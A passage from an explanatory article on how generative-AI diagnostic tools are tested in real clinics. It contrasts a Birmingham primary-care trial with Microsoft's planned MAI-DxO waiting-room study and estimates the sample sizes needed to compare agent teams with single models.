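This trial is the strongest evidence in the field about patients' health, but it doesn't show that the tool improved it. If the trial had measured only reviewers' ratings, it would have looked like a clear success. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first to test generative AI on patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' performance.

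### A planned study of Microsoft's panel

Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess. The system far outscored physicians on written journal cases, but the patient study was still only a plan in October 2026, when *Science* published the benchmark results. In the study, the panel would get its information from people who may be in pain, frightened or unable to remember what medicines they take, rather than from a gatekeeper model that always has an answer.

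The study could show whether the system helps by comparing the panel with the hospital's usual care, but testing the five roles would take a third group of patients, who get the well-instructed single model described earlier. To test the panel's savings, the researchers would also have to let it influence which tests doctors order, or at least record which tests it would have ordered. A waiting-room interview that produced only a list of diagnoses would not provide that information.

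None of the clinic studies described here gave some patients a team of agents and others a single model. Fan and colleagues, who reviewed research up to July 2026, found that researchers assess safety and effects on clinical work less consistently than accuracy, and they call for prospective studies in real clinics. If a single agent had the right diagnosis among its first three in 75% of cases, as AMIE did, and a team did so in 80%, a trial comparing them would need about 1,100 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. In total, that is more than 20 times as many patients as completed the AMIE study.
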